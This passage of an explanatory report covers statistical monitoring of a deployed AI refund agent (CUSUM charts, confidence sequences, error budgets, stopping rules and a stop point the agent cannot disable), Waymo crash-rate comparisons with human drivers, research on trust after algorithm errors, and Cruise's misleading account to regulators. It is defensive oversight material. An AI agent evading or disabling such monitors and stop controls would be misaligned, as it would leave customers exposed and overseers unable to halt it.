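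Here is one possible course of events after the error rate doubles:

| Week after the rise | Errors found | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.4 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 6, close to its average delay of just over six weeks, although no week reached the control chart's limit. By then, the agent has made about 1,500 more errors than it would have at the old rate. If the share of serious errors is unchanged, these extra errors have cost about $330,000. Doubling the audits would cost an extra $500 a week and shorten the delay considerably, so cutting audits can cost more than it saves.

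Both charts assume that errors are independent, which needs checking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analysed 479 occasions on which driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019, and found that Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events. With that extra variation allowed for, Waymo's apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from chance. If the shop's weekly counts vary as much, the shop should widen its control limits by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two, to avoid too many false alarms.

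The same data show why monitoring needs a rate as well as a count. Waymo reported 224 such events and its competitor Zoox 58, but Zoox's cars left autonomous mode about seven times as often per mile. Similarly, refund errors may double in December only because the number of requests doubles.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Checking the results repeatedly makes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval unreliable, as it does in a test before launch. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of results and calculated an interval after every case, up to 3,000. The ordinary intervals all contained the true rate in only 53.5 percent of the streams. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed for repeated checking, contained it throughout in 99.5 percent, but its interval at any one time is wider.

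Many of these methods treat monitoring as a series of bets, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) does. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent's error rate exceeds its limit of 2 percent, and designs the bet to detect a rate of 4 percent. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each audited error multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02, or 2, and each audited correct decision multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The expected amount stays at $1 if the true rate is exactly 2 percent, since 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 1, and shrinks if the true rate is lower.

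Money that isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The shop can therefore check after every audit and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm however long the agent runs. If the true error rate is 4 percent, the alarm takes about 400 audits, or less than two weeks. At 3 percent, the alarm takes several months.

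This test is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. A month at a 1 percent error rate reduces the $1 to about a millionth of a dollar, and if the rate then jumps to 4 percent, the shop needs about 1,700 more audits to get back to $1. A CUSUM avoids this delay because it is in effect the same kind of bet, restarted whenever the money falls below the original stake. But it limits only the average frequency of false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. A shop that expects sudden faults should use a CUSUM to detect them and a confidence sequence to report whether the agent has met its limit since launch.

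Using a model to judge answers can also speed up continuous monitoring. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, their system received one answer with a verified label and 15 that another model had judged. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error since the start crossed the allowed level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm around step 500, compared with 530 using only the verified labels. The delay was still long, partly because the first 200 steps, with easier questions, kept the average down. The default settings also allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

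### Drift and re-measurement after updates

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the system or its surroundings that alters the error rate. The shop can spot some of its causes the same day, before anyone has audited a decision, by tracking the average order value, the share of requests with photographs, the languages customers write in and how often the payment service fails.

Changes in the requests are poor grounds for stopping the agent, though. A sale may double the number of requests about shoes without making any of them harder. Fraudsters who copy genuine claims can also raise the error rate without changing the averages. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should go off only for harmful changes, which requires measuring errors as well as inputs. When its requests change, the shop can audit more of the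 affected kind. For example, if claims with foreign invoices rise from 1 to 5 percent of requests, it can audit 200 of them for $400.

Updates are easier to prepare for because the shop usually knows the date. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, an operator should retest the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. *AURA* (2026) gives an example from a system of AI agents that diagnoses problems in recommendation software. Its developers store each prompt as a numbered version they can restore, and compare it with past results before a model upgrade.

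Replaying saved requests can reveal many problems before release, but the shop should also audit more decisions afterwards. It might check 1,000 random decisions from the new version's first week, for $2,000. Auditors would have about a 5 percent chance of finding 16 or more errors if the error rate is still 1 percent, and an 84 percent chance if it has doubled. The shop should record the version with every decision so that it doesn't combine the old and new versions' results when it calculates the error rate.

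The judge and the auditors can change as well. When the judge's supplier updates its model, the shop can have the old and new judges mark the same decisions, then check a sample of those they mark differently. Auditors may gradually become stricter or more lenient. To detect this, the shop can mix a few of last year's cases into their work, without telling them, and see whether they still reach the same verdicts.

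### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of errors an operator will accept over a fixed period. Software companies commonly use such budgets to decide when to stop releasing new features and start repairing a service. The shop's limit of 5 serious errors per 100,000 requests gives it a budget of 15 per quarter, worth about $300,000.

A budget lets the shop respond gradually. After eight serious errors, it might double its audits and postpone all updates except repairs. After 15, clerks might go back to approving every large refund until the next quarter. The improved agent, with 1 serious error in 80,000 requests, would make fewer than four a quarter on average. The original agent would make 15 in about six weeks, and the shared fault described earlier would cause 15 in about five days.

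Errors found in a sample have to be scaled up to estimate the total. If auditors read a random 1 percent of ordinary requests, each error they find represents about 100 errors among all ordinary requests. If the shop counted only the errors that staff happened to discover, it could lower its measured error rate by checking less.

An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 43 percent chance of making more than 15 serious errors in a quarter, so exceeding the budget slightly doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. A CUSUM tests whether the error rate has changed, whereas the budget limits how much harm the shop accepts. The shop should therefore restore supervision even if the agent used up its budget through bad luck, because customers bear the same losses either way.

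### Stopping rules and a tested way to stop

The shop should write its stopping rules before it needs them, since the people on duty during an incident will be under pressure to keep the service running. In addition to the monthly demotion trigger, it might adopt these:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment above a coded cap | Halt all payments at once |
| Two serious errors with the same cause in a week | Clerks approve every request of that kind |
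| CUSUM above 8 | Clerks approve unusual requests, and auditors read 1,000 more decisions within a week |
| No audit results for three working days | Clerks approve large refunds until audits resume |
| Error budget used up | Clerks approve large refunds until the next quarter |

The fourth rule exists because a broken monitoring system looks much like a period without errors. If the software that draws audit samples fails, the number of errors found drops to zero.

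The responses differ in severity so that staff don't have to choose between ignoring a signal and shutting everything down. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a similar range, from extra logging, to pausing and human confirmation, to isolating the system. It also recommends routing an agent's actions through a separate control point that the agent can't disable. The refund agent's control point is the payment system, which also enforces the caps. Telling the agent to stop would not halt payments already in the queue.

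The shop also has to test how quickly it can stop the agent's payments. Once a month, it could send a planted fault through the live monitoring system, with the payment blocked, and time how long staff take to notice it and how long payments then take to stop. Some drills should take place at night and on weekends, and some should involve a clerk who has never used the stop switch. If payments take 30 minutes to stop, an agent with a $500 cap and 140 requests an hour could still pay out $35,000 after someone gives the order.

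Stopping the agent also requires people to take over its work. Handling every request would take 200 clerks. If the shop has kept only ten, they can decide 5,000 requests a month, and the other 95,000 customers must wait. The managers may hesitate to stop the agent even when the rules require it. But ten clerks can handle all 2,000 large orders, so the shop can stop the agent from deciding those without delaying everyone else.

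## Comparing live performance with people, using driverless taxis

An error rate measured in live use shows whether a system meets a fixed limit. To learn whether the system does better than people, an operator also needs people's error rate for the same work under similar conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis are the fullest public example of this comparison. The company publishes the taxis' crashes and the miles they drive with nobody at the wheel, and anyone can download both and recalculate the crash rate.

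By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from people | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
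|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95 percent (85–99) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent (79–85) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82 percent (77–85) |

### From percentages to crash counts

The crash counts in the table follow from two figures that Waymo gives for each kind of crash. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82 percent. People would therefore have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 crashes, and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3.

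With only three crashes, chance could have changed the result considerably. Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval for its crash rates, which for three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If 0.6 crashes were expected, three or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and if 8.8 were expected, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85 percent fewer than 58.

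The intervals in the table treat the human rate as exact. Waymo's intervals for the reductions allow for chance variation in both the human rate and its own, but this makes little difference because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so it reports 100 percent fewer than human drivers in both cities. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so chance is a very unlikely explanation there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

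The count of three may also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case "unknown" until it obtains the report.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, following the method in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.

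People crash more often per mile in dense areas, so the comparison depends heavily on which streets it covers. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. Its own injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65 percent lower in Los Angeles, and most of the difference between those two results comes from the human benchmark.

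The two rates must also count the same thing. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then hits a car outside its fleet has done no worse than either person, but its rate looks twice as high if the researcher counts crashes for people and crashed vehicles for the fleet. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both.

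NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is based on a national estimate that may not fit these cities, and the intervals don't include its uncertainty. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those human rates are probably somewhat too low. The refund shop would face a similar problem if it audited the agent's decisions but counted clerks' errors only when customers complained.

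Minor crashes are even harder to compare. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, and in 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. NHTSA then exempted some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, but only if another vehicle was involved and the driverless car didn't strike anything. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing total crash rates because no human data follow the new rule.

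The comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways. People crash more often late at night, but the comparison can't adjust for time of day because the data on miles driven are annual averages.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to standardise these choices with the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. It came out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, according to *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Under the checklist, researchers should match crashes with the miles in which they could have happened, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions.

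It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles per crash where people average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where people average 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles further per crash than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50 percent fewer.

Waymo says that its method follows the checklist, which is useful but limited reassurance. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) has a lead author who works for Waymo, though its other authors include staff from Cruise (then a Waymo competitor), IIHS, the reinsurer Swiss Re and universities. A study can also follow every item and still depend on uncertain data, such as the estimate of unreported crashes.

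### Fault, newer cars and better drivers

Waymo counts every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with one of its moving or stopped cars, whoever was at fault. Like police records, its count leaves out cars in valid parking spaces. Counting all crashes avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that a Waymo car provokes, for example by braking suddenly. But it also makes the crash rate depend partly on how well other people drive around the cars. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, 48 percent fewer than expected from human drivers. Another 15 were crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected.

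Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars carrying expensive sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study with Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo helped carry out that study too.

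A careful driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one, and nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. In the earlier invented example, the average crash rate was 1.5 times that of sober, attentive drivers. If that ratio held here, a car with 82 percent fewer crashes than average would still have 73 percent fewer than those drivers.

### Published studies and independent checks

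The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are Waymo staff. It was published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles through January 2025, they found significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which the cars did significantly worse than people. Reviewers can check the method, but not necessarily whether the company reported every crash and mile.

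Publishing the data helps people find mistakes. Waymo links each crash in its files to a federal report number, and it has disclosed that one release wrongly listed eight injury crashes as having no injury. The error didn't affect the rates it had published.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a more independent comparison for IIHS. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports filed by several companies from July 2021 to December 2024, then removed duplicates and incidents such as those in parking garages or under manual control. They read the remaining 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This let them compare the crashes with police records without estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

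They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, over about 50 million miles, would or might have been reported. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for people (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). The reduction was smaller than in Waymo's figures partly because this comparison includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent.

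In San Francisco, the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35 percent. Because Waymo had just 25 crashes there, chance alone puts the uncertainty range for that reduction at roughly 4 to 58 percent. IIHS's human benchmark covered the wider urban area, including Oakland, where driving may be less risky than on the city streets Waymo uses. Waymo also notes that police records in California omit many crashes that only damage property.

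For San Francisco, IIHS used a human injury-crash rate of 1.27 per million miles, far below the human rate of 6.71 that Waymo used. Correcting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes in the same way raises it to about 1.9. The published rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, would then be about 64 percent lower than the human rate instead of 90 percent lower. The cars still do much better than people, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the area chosen for comparison.

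IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with these descriptions. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions recognised this in only seven.

Empty cars also bias the comparison, because fewer people are there to be injured. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. In Jang's comparison of more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference.

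Waymo accepts that injuries fell partly because its cars sometimes drive empty, but points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that the cars avoid collisions and that empty seats aren't the main reason injuries fell.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

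Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to match human drivers. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but press reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car in Tempe, Arizona. Neither account suggests that Waymo's software caused the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both.

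The 275-million-mile figure is also based on deaths on all American roads. IIHS's data on surface streets allow a closer comparison. On those streets, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, people would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's vehicles were involved in two, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their rate is 6.3 / 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. This is slightly above the human rate, so the data don't quite show an improvement. With one fatal crash, the upper bound would be 1.7, and with three it would be 2.9.

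At Waymo's recent pace, less than a month of driving without another fatal crash would bring the bound below 2.2. Even then, the comparison would be uncertain, because the human figure includes faster roads than Waymo's cars mostly use. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in IIHS's sample were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report a separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

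The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that researchers routinely pool versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. The fleet now drives enough to check injury rates over shorter periods. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. At the usual rate, they would have about 34 injury crashes in that distance, and twice that many would be obvious. For deaths, even 50 million miles without one would only rule out rates above 6 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo relies on testing before release to judge whether each new version is safe.

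### What crash rates miss

A car can break an important traffic rule many times without hitting anyone. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin reported about 20 similar violations. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to update their software. The Austin district reported more violations after the update, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

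These violations added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, although each one could have put a child in danger. People also pass stopped school buses illegally, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered. Even if Waymo did better than people by that measure, the repeated violations would suggest a fault shared across its cars that the company could fix.

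Software recalls can be quick because the company controls every car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a later recall involving construction zones. The company started the update on June 16, 2026, and had installed it on every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. The school-bus case shows that installing an update everywhere doesn't prove it works, so the company still has to count violations afterwards.

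Crash rates also leave out the harm from cars that stop. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. It reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

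A stopped car can also delay emergency services. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an article from The Verge reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. According to Infobae, safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams.

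The power cut also showed how much the service depends on remote staff. Waymo's remote assistants answer a car's questions, while the software controls the driving. In February 2026, the company told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Enough assistants for independent requests can be too few when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose that each request takes 30 seconds and each car asks for help once an hour. On average, 25 assistants would be busy. If a power cut made every car ask once every two minutes, Waymo would need 750.

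Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry practice. But its safety data don't show how often the cars request help or how often the remote staff give a wrong answer. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the remote staff together. That is the right measure for passengers and other road users, but it can't show what would happen if the company had fewer assistants per car.

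### What other operators publish

No other American operator publishes enough data for the same test. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its full driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Amazon's Zoox, for example, had ten crashes in IIHS's sample that people would or might have reported to the police, at least nine of them with a driver in the vehicle. Its crash rate would be higher than people's if its cars had driven 2 million miles, but lower than Waymo's if they had driven 10 million.

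Some regulators do require companies to report mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco because both had reported their driverless miles to California, about 1 million for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Cruise has since left the driverless taxi business.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that operators have. In Jang's sample of more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For people, the two numbers are equal. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar but much less certain result. But a low share of one kind of crash doesn't prove a low overall crash rate, because a fleet could rarely hit the vehicle in front and still have many crashes of other kinds.

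Operators also describe remote staff differently in the federal data. Both Waymo and Cruise used remote assistance, but Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selects only crashes with no driver listed therefore gets almost only Waymo's. IIHS wants companies to report their mileage every month by location and to say whether remote staff were driving or only advising. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

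## How a serious error changes trust and what restores it

People may abandon a system with a good record after one serious error. Whether that is justified depends on how much evidence supported the record and on the kind of error. Psychologists have mostly studied a milder situation, in which people see an algorithm make ordinary mistakes and then decide whether to keep using it.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

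*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some first did 15 practice rounds, in which they saw a statistical model's forecasts, their own, or both, next to the true results, while a control group did no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more rounds. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

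Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and when people ranked American states by airline traffic, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In one study the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better, but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

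People who saw the model err lost confidence in it, which brought their estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles 47 percent of the time, while people who had seen only its results guessed 28 percent. The true figure, inferred from the bonuses, was about 18 percent. But the people who had seen the model's results still overrated themselves, guessing 33 percent for their own forecasts when the true figure was about 14 percent.

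People who had seen both sets of results rated the model slightly above themselves, at 37 percent compared with 32, but still tended to bet on themselves. That choice is harder to defend, though it cost them only about 40 cents on average. The researchers asked for the ratings after people had placed their bets, so some people may have been trying to justify their choice.

High expectations may explain part of the reaction. In the airline task, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a tendency to expect machines to be flawless and to treat any failure as proof that the machine is inadequate.

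These experiments used forecasts that are nearly always slightly wrong, so they can't show how people react when a system fails once in 10,000 cases. Research cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) is closer to that situation. It found that after an error, people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans, regardless of how severe the error is.

### Preference for algorithms before they err

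People often prefer algorithms when they haven't seen them fail. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, but half the participants were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

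weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 153 pounds after seeing advice of 163 gives that advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. In a later experiment, 88 percent of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

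These results fit the earlier ones because the participants had not seen the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 studies also chose the model more often than they chose a person, and that other researchers have wrongly cited those studies as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

Two meta-analyses also found that the reaction varies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't require personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI is less favourable than about 58 percent of responses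 to a human. They think the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

How much more harshly people judge an algorithm's errors than a person's also depends on which of them normally makes the decision. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. When officers normally made such decisions, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When algorithms normally made them, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. The case was fictional, but the result suggests that people may forgive the refund agent more readily once it has been in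 use for years, whether or not it has improved.

### Giving people slight control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its output. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting school test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, so the warning about errors was not enough to persuade most people. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it.

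How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose it. In another study, with 816 people, 71 percent chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 10 percentiles and 68 percent when they could adjust them by only two, compared with 47 percent when they couldn't adjust them at all. In a further study, participants used the model and then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Only those who had been unable to adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied. When participants later chose a method for more forecasts, 12 percent of that group relied on the model alone, compared with 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust it.

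Limited adjustment also did little harm to accuracy. People who chose it were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who left the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. People chose their own method, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the people in each group.

Giving people slight control over a system can therefore persuade them to use it again, but it doesn't show that they should. If managers at the refund shop could change any refund by 2 percent, they might feel better about the agent, but it would still make as many serious errors.

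### Matching trust to reliability

John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. They described three properties of trust. Calibration is how well trust matches what a system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of reliability. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions, or changes over time.

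After the refund agent misreads a foreign invoice, a manager who trusts it for some tasks and not others will stop relying on it for foreign invoices but may still let it handle ordinary ones. A manager who trusts or distrusts the agent as a whole has to either accept the risk of more such errors or give up all the benefit of using it.

According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who trust an AI too little may reject help that would improve their decisions, while people who trust it too much can do worse than either they or the AI would alone. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* warns against treating every fall in trust as a bias, because scepticism is sometimes justified.

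### How far one error should move an estimate

Whether it is rational to lose trust after one error depends on the evidence behind that trust. Suppose two shops each believe their agent makes 1 serious error per 100,000 requests. The first has recorded 20 serious errors in 2 million requests. The second has only a supplier's assurance, which it gives as much weight as data from 10,000 of its own requests.

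Bayesian updating combines such beliefs with new results. If a belief is worth *a* errors in *b* requests, and the shop then sees *k* errors in *n* more, the expected error rate becomes

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*)

The formula assumes that errors follow a Poisson distribution and that a gamma distribution, a common choice for uncertain rates, describes the shop's belief. Each shop now sees one serious error in its next 10,000 requests:

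| | Shop with a long record | Shop with an assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the earlier belief | 20 errors in 2,000,000 requests | 0.1 errors in 10,000 requests |
| Estimate before, per 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Calculation | 21 / 2,010,000 | 1.1 / 20,000 |
| Estimate after, per 100,000 | 1.04 | 5.5 |

The first shop's estimate rises by about 4 percent, so its managers have little reason to change anything. The second shop's estimate rises more than fivefold and now exceeds the limit of 5 per 100,000, so its managers would be right to restore supervision. They would need another 90,000 requests without a serious error to bring the estimate back to 1 per 100,000.

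### Errors that no person would make

The calculation treats all serious errors alike, but a strange error may reveal a previously unknown kind of failure. Suppose a shop thinks there is a 2 percent chance its agent has a hidden fault that causes one strange error per 10,000 requests. Without the fault, such errors occur once per 10 million requests.

The shop has about a 37 percent chance of seeing exactly one bizarre error in 10,000 requests if the hidden fault exists, and a 0.1 percent chance if it doesn't. Seeing one therefore makes the odds that the fault exists 0.02 × 0.37 to 0.98 × 0.001, or about 7.5 to 1, which raises its probability from 2 percent to 88 percent. An error the shop already expected, such as paying for a well-forged receipt, would not have changed that probability.

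A long record is only partial evidence against such a fault. Over 2 million requests, the fault would have caused about 200 bizarre errors, so the first shop can be sure that it hasn't been there all along. But the fault may have arrived with last week's update, or may appear only with a new type of invoice. Because every copy of the agent would share the fault, stopping the agent after one such error can be reasonable even if its average error rate is very low.

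### Cruise's crash and what the company left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. An attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and checked before driving on. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but all 950 recalled cars had the fault. Cruise issued a software fix about five weeks after the crash.

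The company's account of the crash caused separate problems. In a report commissioned by Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024) found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff planned to play the video without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Prosecutors later pursued the matter, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

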